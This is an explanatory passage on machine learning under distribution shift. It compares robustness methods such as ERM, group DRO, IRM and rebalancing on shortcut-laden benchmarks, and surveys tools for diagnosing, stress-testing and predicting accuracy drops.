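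Methods with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect a minority class. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with three runs each. When the task was to recognize elderly people, five of the methods had accuracies between 88.0% and 88.4%, but their F1 scores ranged from 4 to 46 out of 100. F1 combines the share of elderly people a model finds with the share of the people it labels elderly who actually are. Because elderly faces are a minority, a model that misses nearly all of them can still be 88% accurate.

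The sixth method, MBDG, learns how images vary between environments and trains on altered versions of the images. It had the highest accuracy for both age (90.2%) and gender (85.3%). For gender, ERM scored 79.0% and group DRO only 55.8%, close to random guessing. A score that low may reflect poor tuning more than a weakness of group DRO.

### When ordinary training clearly fails

Suppose a team trains a model to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes. One hospital's staff picked notes that were likely to contain such mentions, and another hospital contributed ordinary notes. The model can then do well by recognizing the first hospital's abbreviations. If that hospital later sends ordinary notes, the model will overestimate drug abuse there. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this a provenance shift.

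They created such shifts in three text datasets, each of which combined two sources. In training, the two sources were equally common, and so were the two labels, but about 80% of the texts from one source were positive, compared with about 20% from the other. In the test data, these percentages were reversed. The overall frequencies of labels and sources stayed the same, so only the relation between them changed.

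For each algorithm and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings, then reran the best one with five random seeds. The table shows percent accuracy for the group in the reversed test data where the model did worst, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Drug abuse | Patient deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 ± 3 | 37 ± 6 | 51 ± 5 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 ± 3 | 36 ± 9 | 50 ± 5 | 57 |
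| CORAL | 85 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | 49 ± 4 | 58 |
| Mixup | 84 ± 3 | 37 ± 4 | 52 ± 3 | 58 |
| IRM | 85 ± 2 | 40 ± 5 | 51 ± 3 | 59 |
| Last-layer retraining | 85 ± 2 | 35 ± 9 | 58 ± 4 | 60 |
| Upsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 4 | 58 ± 4 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 | 65 |

Upsampling and downsampling had the highest averages of the 18 algorithms compared. Upsampling repeats examples from the rarer combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards examples from the common ones. On the patient death and hate speech tasks, downsampling beat ERM by ten points, or about three standard errors. IRM's three-point lead on patient deaths is smaller than the spread between seeds. On drug abuse, all the methods in the table were within four points of each other.

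Tan and colleagues tracked ERM's accuracy on the reversed test data throughout training, and it never approached the accuracy on data that resembled the training set. Researchers usually save several versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on validation data. Here, even using the test labels to choose the checkpoint would not have produced a satisfactory model. Accuracy on data like the training set was high almost from the start, while accuracy on the reversed data rose slowly or fell. This suggests that the network learned to use the source early on.

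The results were similar on three datasets where sex, race or genre took the place of the source. But rebalancing did not solve the problem, since even the best models for predicting patient deaths were only 47% accurate in the worst group.

### Why robustness methods can miss the shortcut

Methods designed for robustness may have done so little here because a model could simply recognize the source of a text and always give the more common label for that source. During training, this rule is right for 80% of the texts from each source.

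If the two sources serve as the environments, the rule has the same risk in both, so risk extrapolation does not penalize it. Group DRO gives no reason to abandon the rule either, because shifting weight between the sources leaves the risk unchanged. IRM's condition also holds, because the feature "source" has only one value in each environment, and the classifier can assign that value the best guess for that environment.

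Rebalancing makes both labels equally common in each source, so the rule is right only half the time and the model has to learn from the rest of the text. Downsampling to get this balance discards about 60% of the data in this setup, but it did at least as well as upsampling on all three datasets.

Group DRO could detect the shortcut if its groups were the four combinations of source and label, because the shortcut gives the wrong label for every text in two of those groups. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups for Waterbirds the same way, and group DRO was far more accurate than ERM in the worst group.

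Aligning all the features can be counterproductive. When 80% of texts from one source are positive but only 20% from the other, a perfect classifier's outputs should differ between the sources. Tan and colleagues derive a better condition, which is that the prediction should not depend on the source among texts with the same label. A predictor meets this condition if its output would stay the same had the text come from the other source. They prove that, under their causal assumptions, such a predictor keeps the same risk when the link between source and label changes, as long as the overall label frequencies stay the same.

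Imposing the right condition is not enough in practice. CDANN, which aligns features separately for each label, averaged only 56% in their comparison. Behnam and Wang found something similar on Colored MNIST. CIRCE, which imposes the condition that suits the data, had an accuracy of 10.3 ± 0.5%, which is what a model that relied entirely on colour would achieve. ERM had 27.2 ± 11.3%, IRM 21.3 ± 13.2%, and Behnam and Wang's own method 45.2 ± 10.0%, over five runs. All four accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

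ERM is therefore at a serious disadvantage if a shortcut substantially improves predictions in training but becomes misleading in use. PACS has much less of a shortcut. All the images in an environment have the same style, so style does little to predict whether an image shows a dog or a guitar. Robustness methods then have little shortcut reliance to remove, and most of the errors come from images that the network represents poorly.

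### When a benchmark rewards the shortcut

Testing a model in a new environment does not necessarily test its robustness. In the cow and camel example, the background rule beat the shape rule in test environment B, even though the distribution had shifted. A benchmark made up of such environments would rank the background shortcut above the shape rule. To change the ranking, the link between shortcut and label has to weaken until the shortcut is less accurate than the stable features, though it does not have to reverse completely.

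On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the old environment are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". ERM is hard to beat on these benchmarks because giving up any useful feature lowers a model's accuracy in both environments. Tan and colleagues did not find this pattern under provenance shift. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data differed widely in accuracy on the reversed data. But they compared only five runs per dataset, so the range of accuracies on familiar data was narrow.

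One way to check a benchmark is to train a model on the suspected shortcut alone, such as the background of each image, and see how it does in the test environment. If it does well, the benchmark can't show whether other models have avoided that shortcut. Reporting accuracy in the worst group also helps, because a model can fail on a few photographs of cows on sand and still have high average accuracy.

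### Choosing settings without test labels

Every robustness method has settings, such as the weight of its penalty. DomainBed distinguishes three ways to choose them: using held-out examples from the training environments, using an entire held-out training environment, or using the test environment itself. The third is not possible when the deployment environment is unknown, but some researchers still use it. Behnam and Wang, for example, report that they chose their penalty weight from four values by comparing accuracy in the test environment.

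Reporting the best result from four penalty weights overstates a method's accuracy even if the weight has no effect. Suppose all four weights give the same true accuracy, and measured accuracy varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the four will then appear about one point better than it is, and the best of 16 would appear about 1.8 points better. ERM has no penalty weight to choose, so it gains less from this selection. For comparison, Behnam and Wang's method led ERM by 2.1 points on PACS.

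Test labels can also reveal which feature is spurious. On Colored MNIST, colour is the better feature in both training environments, so validating on held-out training images, or on a whole held-out training environment, tends to select settings that lead the model to use colour. Colour is misleading in the test environment, so tuning there tends to select settings that suppress it. Such tuning uses test data to partly solve the problem that IRM was meant to solve without it.

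Differences in setup may also explain why scores for the same method vary so much. On Colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 62.8% for IRM, while Behnam and Wang, who used a different network and fewer images, measured 21.3%.

A fairer approach is to choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group in the validation data, as Tan and colleagues did. This doesn't require data from the test environment, but someone has to know which attribute might be spurious and record it for each validation example.

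### Finding the cause of a drop in accuracy

A developer who can identify the shortcut can rebalance the data or stress-test each candidate model before deployment. If the shortcut is unknown, a pilot study in the new environment may reveal what went wrong. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose DISDE, a method that divides a drop in performance into three parts. It needs labelled examples from the new environment, but fewer than training a new model would.

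Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on cases with features $x$ in each. The two losses can only be compared for features that occur in both environments. The method therefore uses a shared distribution $S$ of features, whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the features under $P$ and $Q$. The rise in average loss is then

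$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}.$$

For example, suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, and the proportions are reversed in a new hospital. The model errs on 10% of young patients in both places, and on 30% of old patients in training but 40% in the new hospital. Its overall error rises from 14% to 34%. On the shared distribution, which is half young and half old, the error would be 20% with the training error rates and 25% with the new hospital's. The 20-point rise consists of 6 points from harder familiar cases, 5 from the changed relation and 9 from unfamiliar cases.

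Nobody can write down the densities when there are many features, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which environment a case came from. They give each training case a weight that rises with its predicted probability of coming from the new environment, and each new case a weight that falls with that probability. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost to each part in their experiments. Standard errors were between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

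| Model and shift | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, from West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Each pattern suggests a different remedy. In the Maryland example, Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the features, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, adding data from older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so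 they knew which remedy should work.

The satellite images show how feature alignment can fail. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. DANN made the features from the two periods look more alike, as intended, and lost less accuracy to unfamiliar cases. But the relation between those features and the labels then changed more. In total, DANN lost 7.0 points of accuracy, compared with 7.4 for ERM.

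DISDE only works if the two environments share some kinds of cases. It also applies only to average losses, so it can't explain a drop in worst-group accuracy. It describes a shift that has already happened, which gives little information about the next one.

### Searching for the worst plausible shift

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to look for a model's weaknesses using only training data. The developer specifies which mechanisms may change and by how much, and the method estimates the highest loss within those limits.

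One of their examples is a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order it for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. They add a parameter $\delta$ to the log-odds of ordering the test, so $\delta = 1$ raises the rates to 50% and 88%. If the two rates could change without limit, the worst case would be a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting the size of $\delta$ excludes such absurd policies.

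In principle, the developer could estimate the loss for any $\delta$ by reweighting the training cases. But a few cases may get enormous weights, and searching for the worst $\delta$ is hard in general. Thams and colleagues therefore use a quadratic approximation,

$$E_\delta[\ell]\approx E[\ell]+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a case, and $g$ and $H$ describe the slope and curvature of the average loss at $\delta=0$. Fast algorithms can find the maximum of this expression when the length of $\delta$ has a limit. In the example, a uniform change in testing gives a simple formula for $g$: it is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same disease status. If the model errs more often on tested patients than on untested ones with the same status, a small increase in testing raises the average loss.

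They tested the method on computer-generated faces, where they could check its answers by generating new data. A classifier predicted gender from the image, and 31 parameters controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on gender and age. The worst shift the method found, with $\delta$ limited to a length of 2, lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average over 100 simulations. The method had predicted 86.3%. In 96 of the simulations, it found a more harmful shift than a search based on reweighting did. One of the shifts increased the share of older women who are bald from 5% to 11%.

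With the limit raised to 8, the average drop was 23 points, so the answer depends heavily on which shifts the developer considers plausible. The method also requires a record of every attribute whose mechanism may change. If the developer omits a mechanism, the estimate may be too optimistic. The faces test, for example, did not cover changes in how the images look when all the attributes stay the same.

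The method works with any model because it needs only the loss on each case. A developer could therefore run the same search on models trained with ERM and other methods and choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

Tan and colleagues recommend a simpler stress test when the suspected attribute is known. The developer resamples labelled data to vary the strength of the link between the attribute and the label, and measures accuracy at each strength. In their three source datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the link moved away from its training value, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97. A steep line is a sign that the model depends on the attribute. The test covers only that attribute, and they tried it with only two sources and two labels.

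### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have inputs from the new environment but no labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods that try to predict a model's accuracy from such data. The comparison used 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets.

One of the better methods, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of validation cases, ATC finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those cases. If the model exceeds that level on only 75% of the new cases, ATC predicts 75% accuracy. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new inputs, since agreement and accuracy tend to rise together.

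No method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled data without assumptions. Suppose two environments have identical inputs but opposite yes-or-no labels. The method would predict the same accuracy in both, but a model that is right in 90% of cases in one would be right in only 10% in the other. ATC, for example, assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way as before the shift.

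Yu and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models on a dataset. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test dataset | Type of shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
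| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

ATC worked on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement worked on 20, including many with natural shifts. Both failed on the last three datasets in the table, which consist of groups where a spurious correlation misleads the model. For example, many models learn to associate blond hair with women, and then confidently give the wrong answer for blond men. So the predictions are least reliable on the kind of data where the choice of training method can matter most.

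Some failures have a simpler cause, which is that the test data contain only one class. A method called COT compares the labels that a model predicts for the new data with the label frequencies in the validation data. Its correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, so it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order. All the birds in that test group are water birds, so a model that classifies every one correctly predicts a single label and seems to have the largest error. Single-class test data can't fully explain the failures, though, because Yu and colleagues tested five other methods on PACS one class at a time, without a strong spurious correlation, and the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79.

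The predictions also depend on pretraining. On PACS, ATC ranked models better when they had been pretrained without class labels, perhaps because such models are less overconfident. But even with a perfect ranking, a developer would not know whether the best model is accurate enough to use.

Researchers can answer that question directly with a small labelled sample. For patient deaths, ERM had an accuracy of 37% in the worst group and downsampling had 47%. If each model were tested on 200 labelled cases from that group, a gap of this size would be about two standard errors.
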